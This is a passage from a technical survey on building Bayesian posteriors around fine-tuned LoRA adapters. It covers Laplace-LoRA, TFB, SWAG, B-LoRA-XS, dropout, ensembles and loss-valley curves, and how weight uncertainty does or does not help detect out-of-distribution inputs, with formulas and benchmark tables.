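A team that already has a fine-tuned adapter can build a distribution around it, or combine several adapters, instead of retraining with a method such as BLoB or IVON. The trained weights usually serve as the centre of the distribution, so the main choice is its width. A width derived from Bayes' rule would shrink as the training data grew, but several of the methods below choose the width in some other way.

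### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian around its peak. At the peak the slope of the log posterior is zero, so nearby the log posterior is roughly a constant minus a quadratic. The exponential of such a function is a Gaussian:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\left(w_{\text{MAP}},\, \Sigma\right), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior and $F$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the trained weights. As in IVON, the precisions from the data and the prior add, so more data makes the Gaussian narrower.

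Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied this to LoRA under the name Laplace-LoRA. The exact curvature of a neural network can have the wrong sign in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. They therefore use the Fisher information:

$$F = \sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, w)}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x_n, w)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_n, w)^\top\right]$$

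The average is taken over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and the result is never negative in any direction. Yang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ after training by maximising the approximation's estimate of $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, which requires no validation set. They fine-tuned with a weight decay of zero and added the prior only afterwards, so their "MAP" weights are closer to a maximum likelihood estimate, and the centre is not strictly the peak of the resulting posterior.

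$F$ is as large as the adapter's full covariance matrix, so it is also too large to store. Laplace-LoRA ignores correlations between layers and, within each layer, relies on the fact that the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. Kronecker factoring averages the two parts separately:

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[a a^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[g g^\top\right]$$

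The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. In a rank-8 adapter for an attention matrix of Llama 2 7B, $A$ takes 4,096 inputs and produces 8 outputs. The full curvature matrix for the 32,768 weights of $A$ has about 1.07 billion entries, while the two factors together have 16.8 million.

That is still as many numbers as the frozen weight matrix contains, and each adapted matrix needs two large factors, one for $A$ and one for $B$. Covering the query and value matrices in all 32 layers would take about 2.1 billion numbers. The large factors grow with the square of the network's width, so storing them would cancel LoRA's memory savings at any model size. Yang and colleagues instead keep only a rank-10 approximation of each large factor, which grows in proportion to the width. They measured 1–5% more memory use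 than plain LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter model. Dropping correlations altogether would use even less memory, but their diagonal version did not consistently improve calibration.

To make a prediction, one could draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw. In directions that the data barely constrain, however, the Gaussian is nearly as wide as the prior, and a draw can land where the real network performs badly. Laplace-LoRA instead replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

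$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_{\text{MAP}}) + J(x)\,(w - w_{\text{MAP}})$$

$J(x)$ contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every adapter weight. Since the logits are now linear in $w$, they have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $J \Sigma J^\top$. The method samples logits from this distribution, converts each sample into probabilities and averages the probabilities. Sampling takes almost no compute, but computing $J(x)$ takes one backward pass per possible answer. This is manageable for multiple-choice questions with four options. For free text, $J(x)$ would need a row of millions of numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

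On WinoGrande-Small, Laplace-LoRA cut the ECE of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B from 31.2% to 2.1% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, gave most of the same improvement on in-distribution data. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for validation, temperature scaling reduced NLL on WinoGrande-Small from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 0.66. Laplace-LoRA had slightly lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets and lower ECE on five.

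### Training-Free Bayesianization

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TFB, a method that adds random noise to a trained adapter and looks for the largest amount that does little harm to performance. It uses no curvature or gradients.

Equal noise on every entry of $A$ would not work well, because $B$ stretches some directions more than others. The same product $BA$ can also come from many different pairs of matrices, and each pair would give a different distribution. TFB first applies a singular value decomposition, which writes $B$ as $U\,\text{diag}(d)\,V^\top$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each singular value $d_i$ is the amount by which $B$ stretches one direction. The method then regroups the adapter without changing its product:

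$$B' = U\,\text{diag}(d), \qquad A' = V^\top A, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } A'_{ij} = \frac{\sigma}{d_i}$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.004$ and the singular values are 4 and 0.5. The two rows of $A'$ get noise of size 0.001 and 0.008, and multiplying each by its singular value $d_i$ gives 0.004 in both cases. The noise in the full weight matrix is therefore equally strong in every direction that the adapter can reach, regardless of which pair of matrices training produced.

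A binary search sets a single $\sigma$ for all layers. Shi and colleagues take 500 training inputs as an anchor dataset, label them with the adapter's own answers and allow NLL to change by 0.3%. The search starts with a range of 0.001 to 0.015 and tries the midpoint, 0.008. If NLL changes too much, 0.008 becomes the new upper limit; otherwise, it becomes the new lower limit. Five rounds narrow the range to about 0.0004. The search took 1,203 seconds on WinoGrande-Small, compared with 338 seconds for fine-tuning, but on the larger BoolQ dataset it took less than a quarter of the fine-tuning time.

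For a Llama 3.1 8B adapter trained on six datasets together, TFB reduced ECE from 4.74% to 1.05%, while accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.45%. The TFB paper's main comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which, like TFB, tunes a single number.

Whether the result is a posterior depends on how much the word demands. Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex in $\sigma$ over the range searched, TFB has the same solution as a generalised form of variational inference:

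$$\min_{\sigma}\; \text{NLL}(\sigma) + \beta\, \text{KL}\left[q_\sigma \,\|\, p\right]$$

Here $q_\sigma$ is the noisy adapter and $p$ is a Gaussian prior, which their proof centres on the trained weights, $W_0 + BA$. The data determine this centre, so $p$ does not describe beliefs held before training.

The theorem also allows any $\beta$, each with its own tolerance, whereas ordinary variational inference requires $\beta = 1/N$ for $N$ training examples. A given tolerance can imply a $\beta$ far below $1/N$. If NLL rises in proportion to $\sigma^2$ and the prior is much wider than the noise, the best $\sigma$ raises NLL by $\beta k/2$, where $k$ is the number of noisy entries. For an adapter with two million such entries, an NLL of 0.3 and 640 training examples, a tolerance of 0.3% then implies a $\beta$ of about $9 \times 10^{-10}$, more than a million times smaller than 1/640.

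In practice, the tolerance sets the posterior's width. TFB's search gave an average $\sigma$ of 0.0045 on WinoGrande-Small, which has 640 training examples, and 0.0041 on BoolQ, which has 9,427. The tasks differ, but if every example were equally informative, Bayes' rule would make the second value just over a quarter of the first. TFB is better understood as a test of how much noise an adapter tolerates, with a variational interpretation added afterwards.

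### SWAG and projected subspaces

Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) takes the width from the path of training. Once the weights have reached a good region, gradient descent continues at a constant learning rate, and the noise of the mini-batches keeps them moving around. SWAG records the weights at intervals, usually once per epoch, and fits a Gaussian to the $T$ recorded settings:

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \frac{1}{K-1}\hat D \hat D^\top\right)$$

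$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ contains each weight's variance along the path. The columns of $\hat D$ are the last $K$ deviations from the running mean, which capture the main correlations between weights without a full covariance matrix. If a weight takes the values 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.46, its mean is 0.50 and its variance is 0.0008.

This spread depends on the optimiser as well as the data. For one weight with a quadratic loss of curvature $c$, a small learning rate $\eta$ and gradient noise of variance $s^2$, the weight's variance along the training path settles at about $\eta s^2/2c$. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the variance, even though the data are the same. Adding training data at the same learning rate and batch size leaves the variance roughly unchanged, because $c$ depends on the average loss and $s^2$ on the mini-batches.

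In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) fitted SWAG to the adapter weights of Llama 2 7B. On OpenBookQA science questions, the ordinary adapter reached 77.9% accuracy with an NLL of 0.68. Using only the averaged weights raised accuracy to 81.2% but worsened NLL to 1.00. Sampling from the Gaussian around the same average gave 81.9% and 0.60. Averaging the weights therefore produced most of the accuracy gain, and sampling corrected the overconfidence.

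Storing $K$ deviations along with the mean and the variances takes $K + 2$ numbers for every adapter weight. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, reduce the number of weights instead. Their adapter has a small square matrix $R$ in the middle:

$$W = W_0 + BRA$$

$B$ and $A$ come from the largest singular values and vectors of the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and stay frozen, so fine-tuning learns only the $r^2$ entries of $R$. At rank 8, $R$ has 64 entries, compared with 65,536 in an ordinary adapter for a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix. B-LoRA-XS fits a SWAG posterior to these entries of $R$.

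On four language tasks with RoBERTa-large, which is much smaller than Llama 2 7B, B-LoRA-XS matched the calibration of SWAG applied to ordinary adapters while typically using 5 to 15 times fewer parameters. As few as two deviation vectors were enough. The choice of subspace mattered more than the form of the covariance, and random projections did much worse than those taken from $W_0$.

The small subspace lowers accuracy on harder tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, B-LoRA-XS with Llama 2 7B got 54.2% right at rank 32 and 62.3% at rank 64, compared with 65.3% for Laplace-LoRA. At rank 64 its ECE was 20.5%, while a Laplace approximation over the same kind of core matrix had 7.9%. Dubovik and colleagues also trained $A$, $B$ and $R$ together and then put a Laplace posterior on $R$ alone. This posterior used about 16,000 numbers, compared with 5.6 million for Laplace-LoRA.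 Its calibration was about as good as Laplace-LoRA's on three datasets, so good calibration on familiar data evidently doesn't require a distribution over the whole adapter.

### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, sets a random fraction of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step. It is normally switched off for prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on and averages the predictions from several random passes. Zeroing an input is equivalent to zeroing the matching column of $A$, so each pass uses different weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximately maximises an evidence lower bound for this kind of distribution over weights.

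The dropout rate fixes the posterior's relative width. At the usual rate of 0.1, each column is absent from a tenth of the passes and scaled up by 1/0.9 in the rest. The standard deviation of every weight is then a third of its mean, regardless of how many examples the adapter was trained on. Yang and colleagues averaged ten passes and found only marginal gains, with ECE on WinoGrande-Small falling from 31.2% to 29.4%.

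In a deep ensemble of adapters, each random seed gives different starting values for $A$ and a different order of the data. All the adapters share one frozen model, so storing them takes little space. Every run also starts from the same model, because $BA$ is initially zero, and this may limit how much the adapters disagree. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an ensemble of three adapters reduced ECE on WinoGrande-Small to 24.7%. Onal and colleagues combined five and saw almost no change in accuracy or calibration on most of their datasets.

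Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Wilson and Izmailov, whom Onal and colleagues follow, argued in 2020 that ensembles approximate the Bayesian model average. This average is an integral over all weight settings, but only a few can be evaluated, so they argued for choosing good settings that give different predictions. Separate training runs may find such settings in several regions, or modes, of the posterior, while a Gaussian around one solution covers only one mode.

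The objection is that nothing in the procedure makes the ensemble's members represent the posterior. If the loss has a single minimum, every run finds it and the members agree, even if the dataset is tiny and the true posterior is wide. If there are several minima, the ensemble can also give them the wrong share of the average. Suppose two regions have equally high posterior peaks, but the first is wider and contains 90% of the posterior probability. If models in the first region give an answer a probability of 0.8 and models in the second give it 0.2, the Bayesian average is 0.74, but an ensemble whose runs reach the two regions equally often gives 0.5.

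Adding members to the ensemble would not fix either problem, because they show where training tends to end up, which need not match the posterior. An ensemble can still approximate the Bayesian average well when differences between modes matter more than the width of each mode. That has to be tested case by case, and good predictions alone are not evidence for Bayes' rule.

### One mode or many

MultiSWAG fits a SWAG Gaussian around each member of an ensemble. Onal and colleagues used five members and 15 sampled models, and reached 82.8% accuracy and an NLL of 0.49 on OpenBookQA, compared with 81.9% and 0.60 for a single SWAG Gaussian. When they instead averaged the weights within each run and then combined the five runs, without Gaussian sampling, accuracy was 83.3% but the NLL was 1.00. They attribute the accuracy gain to using weight averaging together with several modes.

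However, separate modes in an adapter's weights can represent the same model. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves the adapter's effect unchanged, since $(-B)(-A) = BA$. Yet halfway along the line between $(B, A)$ and $(-B, -A)$, both matrices are zero and the network is back at its pretrained state. A high loss on the line between two adapters therefore doesn't prove that they make different predictions.

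In May 2026, Dold, Sommer and colleagues, in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, examined the space between adapters of Qwen2.5-7B. On straight lines between independently trained adapters, the training loss rose to a clear peak near the middle. They then looked for curved routes. With one adjustable point, or handle, the route between adapters $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$ is

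$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_0 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_1 + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Each training step picks a random $t$, runs the network with the weights $\theta(t)$ and adjusts the handle $\theta_1$ to reduce the loss. Longer curves join several such segments. When the adapters at the ends of each segment stayed fixed, the loss peaks shrank but did not vanish. When these adapters could move too, the training loss was low along nearly the whole curve, but this did not always hold on test data.

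Dold and colleagues predict by averaging models at evenly spaced points on the curve. Models on these curves disagreed with one another more than the members of an ensemble built from the same adapters, so the points on a curve were not just different ways of writing the same model. The average gives every point equal weight, which departs from Bayes' rule. Weighting points by their likelihood made the predictions overconfident and little better than a point estimate, because even small differences in loss greatly change the likelihood. With 2,000 training examples, a difference of 0.01 in average loss makes one point $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times more likely than another. Dold and colleagues argue that such weights would also count the data twice, because training has already fitted the curve to the same examples.

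The in-distribution tests use negative log-likelihood (NLL) to compare posteriors that cover one mode with posteriors that cover many. The last column reports results for a curve through nine fixed adapters, with two intermediate control points per segment.

| Dataset | One adapter | BLoB (one mode) | Ensemble of nine | Curve through nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.393 | 0.278 | 0.287 | 0.267 |
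| ARC-Easy | 0.131 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.233 |
| WinoGrande-Medium | 0.432 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.378 |
| WinoGrande-Small | 0.583 | 0.485 | 0.493 | 0.450 |
| BoolQ | 0.273 | 0.225 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| Mean | 0.345 | 0.277 | 0.287 | 0.282 |

All three averages beat a single adapter overall, but covering more modes did not consistently improve on BLoB. The training recipes differed, and many of the gaps are within the variation between random seeds. Earlier papers on BLoB and ScalaBL reported larger leads over ensembles. Dold and colleagues say their ensembles did better because they trained them for longer and with more regularisation. The curve also takes a lot of computation, with 45,000 training steps for the nine adapters, 10,000 more for the handles, and 49 forward passes per prediction.

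The table below compares the costs, with the numbers of samples that the papers used. Storage is in addition to the frozen base model.

| Method | Storage | Training beyond one ordinary run | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | Adapter and low-rank curvature factors | None, but one pass over the data to compute curvature | 1, plus a backward pass per possible answer |
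| TFB | Adapter, its singular values and $\sigma$ | None, but a five-round search on 500 examples | 10 |
| SWAG-LoRA | $K + 2$ numbers per adapter weight | Further epochs at a constant learning rate | 15 |
| B-LoRA-XS | Frozen $A$ and $B$, and $K + 2$ numbers per entry of $R$ | Further epochs to collect weights | 1 per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Adapter | None if training used dropout | 10–15 |
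| Ensemble of $M$ adapters | $M$ adapters | $M - 1$ more runs | $M$ |
| Curve through nine adapters | Nine adapters and 16 handles | Eight more runs and 10,000 steps for the curve | 49 |

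## When does weight uncertainty reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Weight uncertainty helps to detect an unfamiliar input if the plausible weight settings disagree about it while agreeing on familiar inputs. To measure disagreement, let $\bar p$ be the average of the answer probabilities from $S$ weight settings drawn from the posterior. Entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, measures how uncertain any set of probabilities is. It is zero when one answer has probability 1 and highest when all answers are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

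$$\underbrace{H\left[\bar p\right]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\left[p(y \mid x, w_s)\right]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I\left[y; w \mid x, D\right]}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Expected entropy is the average uncertainty within each sampled model. Mutual information is the rest of the total uncertainty, and it measures how much the models disagree. It also equals the amount one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label. The table shows three inputs to a classifier with two possible answers and two sampled weight settings.

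| Input | Probability of A, sample 1 | Probability of A, sample 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The averaged prediction is 50–50 for both the ambiguous and the disputed input, so their predictive entropy is the same. A blurred image from the training distribution may have no clear label, and a detector that uses predictive entropy would flag it as unfamiliar. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, therefore recommend a score based on disagreement alone.

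Expected entropy includes uncertainty from any weakness that all the sampled models share, such as one in the frozen weights beneath an adapter. Its usual name, aleatoric uncertainty, is too narrow because it refers only to noise in the data that no further training could remove. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, illustrate a shared weakness with the example of asking a language model for the square root of 123,456,789. The answer is definite, but every sampled model may spread its probability over many answers because the architecture can't do the calculation.

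### From logit variance to confidence

The linearised network used in Laplace-LoRA gives a measure of disagreement without any sampling. A classifier with two answers needs only one logit, so $J(x)$ is a single row of derivatives, and weights with covariance $\Sigma$ give the logit a variance of

$$v(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$$

For a Bayesian last layer, $J(x)$ is the list of features, and the formula is exact. Suppose there are two features whose weights have means 1 and 0 and variances 0.01 and 4. The second weight is uncertain because the second feature hardly varied in the training data. A familiar input with features (2, 0.1) has a mean logit of 2 and a variance of 0.01 × 4 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.08. An unfamiliar input with features (2, 2) also has a mean logit of 2, but its variance is 0.01 × 4 + 4 × 4, or about 16.

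The point estimate gives both inputs the same probability, $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The Bayesian prediction averages $\sigma$ over a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. This average has no exact formula, but a standard approximation is

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

With $m = 2$ and $v = 16$, the square root is 2.70 and the probability falls to $\sigma(0.74)$, or about 0.68. For the familiar input it stays at 0.88. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates two inputs that the point estimate could not distinguish. Temperature scaling could not separate them, because it gives equal logits equal confidence at every temperature.

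The variance lowers the confidence but cannot change the answer. If the logit's distribution is symmetric about its mean $m$, every value $m + e$ has an equally likely partner $m - e$. When $m$ is positive,

$$\sigma(m + e) + \sigma(m - e) > \sigma(e) + \sigma(-e) = 1$$

Each pair therefore averages more than 0.5, and so does the whole distribution. For example, with $m = 2$ and $e = 4$ the two probabilities are 0.998 and 0.119, which average 0.56. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves the same property for the approximation above. The paper presents this as an advantage because adding a Gaussian to a trained network then cannot reduce its accuracy, though it cannot raise accuracy either.

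Averaging can still change an answer if the logit's distribution is skewed, as it may be when a method runs the real network with each weight sample. It can also change the answer when there are more than two options. Suppose A, B and C have mean logits of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and only B's logit is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10. A has the highest probability under the point estimate. But B's logit is far above the others in nearly half the samples, so averaging gives B a probability of about 0.47, compared with 0.28 for A and 0.25 for C. B comes out ahead because its logit is uncertain, which is not evidence that B is right.

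### Far from the training data

Kristiadi and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\delta$, it eventually stays in one region, where the logit grows in proportion to $\delta$. In 2019, Hein and colleagues had used this fact to prove that a point estimate's confidence almost always approaches 1 as $\delta$ grows, even when the input is meaningless.

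With a Gaussian over the weights, the logit's standard deviation also grows in proportion to $\delta$. The two growth rates cancel in the approximation, so confidence levels off below 1. For a last-layer Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction that the data determined most precisely. A distribution over the last layer alone is enough for this guarantee, hence the "just a bit" in the title.

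However, the limit may be very close to 1. In the two-feature example, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01 and the bound is only about one ten-millionth below 1. If the features grow in proportion to $\delta$, confidence levels off at 0.69 along the direction (2, 2), but rises to 0.99999 along the familiar direction (2, 0.1). More training data reduces $\lambda_{\min}$ and so weakens the guarantee. A wider prior lowers confidence far away, but also on familiar inputs.

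The experimental results depended heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. Kristiadi and colleagues added a last-layer Laplace approximation to image classifiers and compared the AUROC of the resulting confidence scores with that of the original networks and of temperature scaling. The noise in the table is random pixels multiplied by 2,000.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Point estimate | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace |
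|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.096 |

The gain was very large on scaled noise for CIFAR-10 but small on real images. On MNIST, the last-layer method still assigned 99.9% confidence to the noise, as the bound allows, although a Laplace approximation over all layers reached 0.973. The width of the prior had also been chosen partly to give low confidence on unscaled random noise, so the test noise was not entirely new to the method.

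Later in 2020, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig) addressed the remaining overconfidence by adding a model with infinitely many ReLU features to a trained Bayesian network. The added model's variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so the standard deviation outgrows the logit. Confidence far from the data then falls to chance, while predictions near the data stay the same. But real unfamiliar images have pixel values in the ordinary range, so a guarantee about infinitely distant inputs has limited bearing on them.

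### Features and priors

A last-layer posterior can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the network maps both to the same features. Both images then get the same mean logit and the same variance, whatever the posterior's covariance matrix. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse and argues that the training objective encourages it in deep kernel learning, which puts a Bayesian model on top of learned features. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs gains nothing in training from features that distinguish an airplane from a cat. A posterior over an adapter in earlier layers can vary the features themselves, so predictions for the unfamiliar image may differ between samples, but they won't necessarily.

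Li and colleagues extend the objection to all detectors that use a classifier's features or logits. Such a detector measures whether an input has atypical features or a low-confidence prediction, and an input from another distribution may have neither. Usually only a few feature dimensions separate the familiar data from a given kind of unfamiliar data, and the detector has no way to identify them without examples of the unfamiliar data.

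Even with perfect features and an exact posterior, Bayes' rule does not guarantee that posterior samples will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Henning and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which only two functions, $g$ and $h$, are possible, and they give different outputs for every input. Training data from $g$ rule out $h$, so no uncertainty about the function remains, even far from the data. For samples to disagree only on unfamiliar inputs, the prior must include many functions that match on the training data and differ elsewhere.

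A Gaussian process makes the role of the prior precise. It is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a kernel $k(x, x')$, the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance at a new input $x$ is

$$k(x, x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i)$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs and on $x$. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs and decays quickly as the distance grows. The first term is then constant, and the sum resembles an estimate of how densely the training data cover the area around $x$. Variance is low near the data and high everywhere else, which is what a detector needs.

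Under suitable priors, neural networks with infinitely wide layers are also Gaussian processes, so exact Bayesian inference is possible for them. Henning and colleagues applied exact inference to points from two clusters in a plane. The uncertainty followed the shape of the data with the RBF kernel, but not with ReLU units. They then approximated the posterior of networks of ordinary width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and saw the same pattern. Poor approximation of the posterior therefore does not explain the problem.

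The ReLU kernel also helps to reconcile this result with the theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues. For one hidden layer and inputs with $n$ entries, the prior variance is

$$k(x, x) = v_b + \frac{v_w}{2}\left(v_b + \frac{v_w \lVert x \rVert^2}{n}\right)$$

where $v_b$ and $v_w$ set the prior variances of the biases and weights. It grows with the length of $x$, so extremely large inputs start out very uncertain. But an input of all zeros starts with the least uncertainty of any, even if nothing like it appears in the training data. Large variance at great distances is therefore compatible with poor detection of unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size.

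D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, found that replacing ReLU with cosine units gave a network whose uncertainty closely resembled that of the RBF kernel. In a one-dimensional example, two priors over the weights of the same network both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty outside it. They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits. Its lowest uncertainty on a clothing image was below its highest uncertainty on a test digit, so the two groups overlap, but this comparison does not show by how much.

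Their last argument is that detection and generalisation can require opposite priors. Suppose the data follow a repeating wave. A model with a prior restricted to periodic functions learns the wave from a few cycles and extends it in both directions with little uncertainty. With an RBF prior, the model becomes uncertain as soon as the data end. In their example, the periodic prior had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF prior, although the results varied widely. If the wave continues beyond the training range, the periodic prior would be the better choice for accuracy under shift, but it would be useless for detecting that an input lies outside that range.

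Bayesian scores can still work in practice. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores beat their deterministic counterparts. Small datasets leave more weight settings plausible, which gives the scores more disagreement to measure. Many fine-tuning datasets are this small or smaller.

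### Detection with fine-tuned models

Dubovik and colleagues tested B-LoRA-XS, which fits a SWAG posterior to a small core matrix in each adapter. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The unfamiliar inputs came from MRPC, a set of paraphrase pairs, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The comparison includes LoRA-XS, the same small adapter without a posterior, and SWAG on ordinary LoRA adapters. With two possible answers, entropy is at most 0.69.

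| Method and score | Mean entropy, MRPC | Mean entropy, SST-2 | AUROC, MRPC | AUROC, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, predictive entropy | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| LoRA-XS, predictive entropy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| SWAG on LoRA, predictive entropy | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| B-LoRA-XS, predictive entropy | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| B-LoRA-XS, mutual information | – | – | 0.58 | 0.64 |

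A method could have high entropy on unfamiliar text and still be poor at detecting it. SWAG on ordinary adapters had about the same mean entropy as B-LoRA-XS on both unfamiliar datasets, but its AUROC was below 0.5 because it tended to be at least as uncertain about familiar sentences. Plain LoRA was almost always confident, but small differences in its confidence still distinguished unfamiliar from familiar inputs better than chance.

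Adding the posterior to LoRA-XS raised AUROC by 0.03 on MRPC and lowered it by 0.10 on SST-2. Mutual information should work better than predictive entropy in theory, but it did worse on both datasets. Dubovik and colleagues found that most of B-LoRA-XS's separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs came from expected entropy. They credit both the small subspace and Bayesian learning, but the SST-2 results suggest that the subspace mattered more.

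The last-layer filter provides the strongest result in favour of Bayesian detection. Marković and colleagues trained it on frozen features from DINOv3-Huge and used the model's highest predicted probability as the detection score. They compared it with an ordinary last layer with temperature scaling and with Variational Bayesian Last Layers (VBLL), which learns a Gaussian by gradient descent. The table gives the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, which is the share of one group of inputs that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly.

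| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Temperature scaling | VBLL | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The filter's rate was lower than that of the better of the other two methods by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. All three methods used identical features, and even the ordinary layer made few errors with CIFAR-10, so much of the detection performance evidently came from the pretrained features. It is less clear how much of the filter's advantage came from its covariance, because the filter also learned different mean weights and the experiment did not test those weights with the covariance removed. Marković and colleagues call the result indirect evidence that the covariance is informative. Despite its better detection, the filter did not always give better probabilities on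 familiar data, and it had the worst NLL of the three methods on CIFAR-100.

The advantage shrank when Marković and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet. Averaged over four shifted versions of ImageNet, the filter's final AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.662 for the ordinary layer with temperature scaling and 0.656 for VBLL. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar classes, detection peaked partway through training and then declined for every method. The filter's AUROC fell by 0.073 from its peak and the ordinary layer's by 0.059, while accuracy and NLL on the same images held steady or improved. Marković and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' close fit to ImageNet, which made them more confident on the renditions too. That confidence is not necessarily a fault if the models classify the renditions correctly. The results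 also show that a single training run can improve generalisation while weakening detection.

Balabanov and Linander measured disagreement directly in language models. They trained ensembles of five rank-8 adapters for Mistral-7B, each ensemble on one of three multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA, the STEM questions from MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and the social science questions from MMLU. They then tested each ensemble on held-out questions from its own dataset and the other two.

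As hoped, the ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA usually had higher predictive entropy and mutual information on MMLU questions than on CommonsenseQA questions, although the two groups overlapped a good deal. When it got STEM questions wrong, it often had high entropy but low mutual information, meaning that its members made similarly uncertain predictions. A detector based on disagreement alone would have missed many of these errors. When training continued past the best validation loss, entropy on the social science questions fell as the ensemble became confident in some wrong answers.

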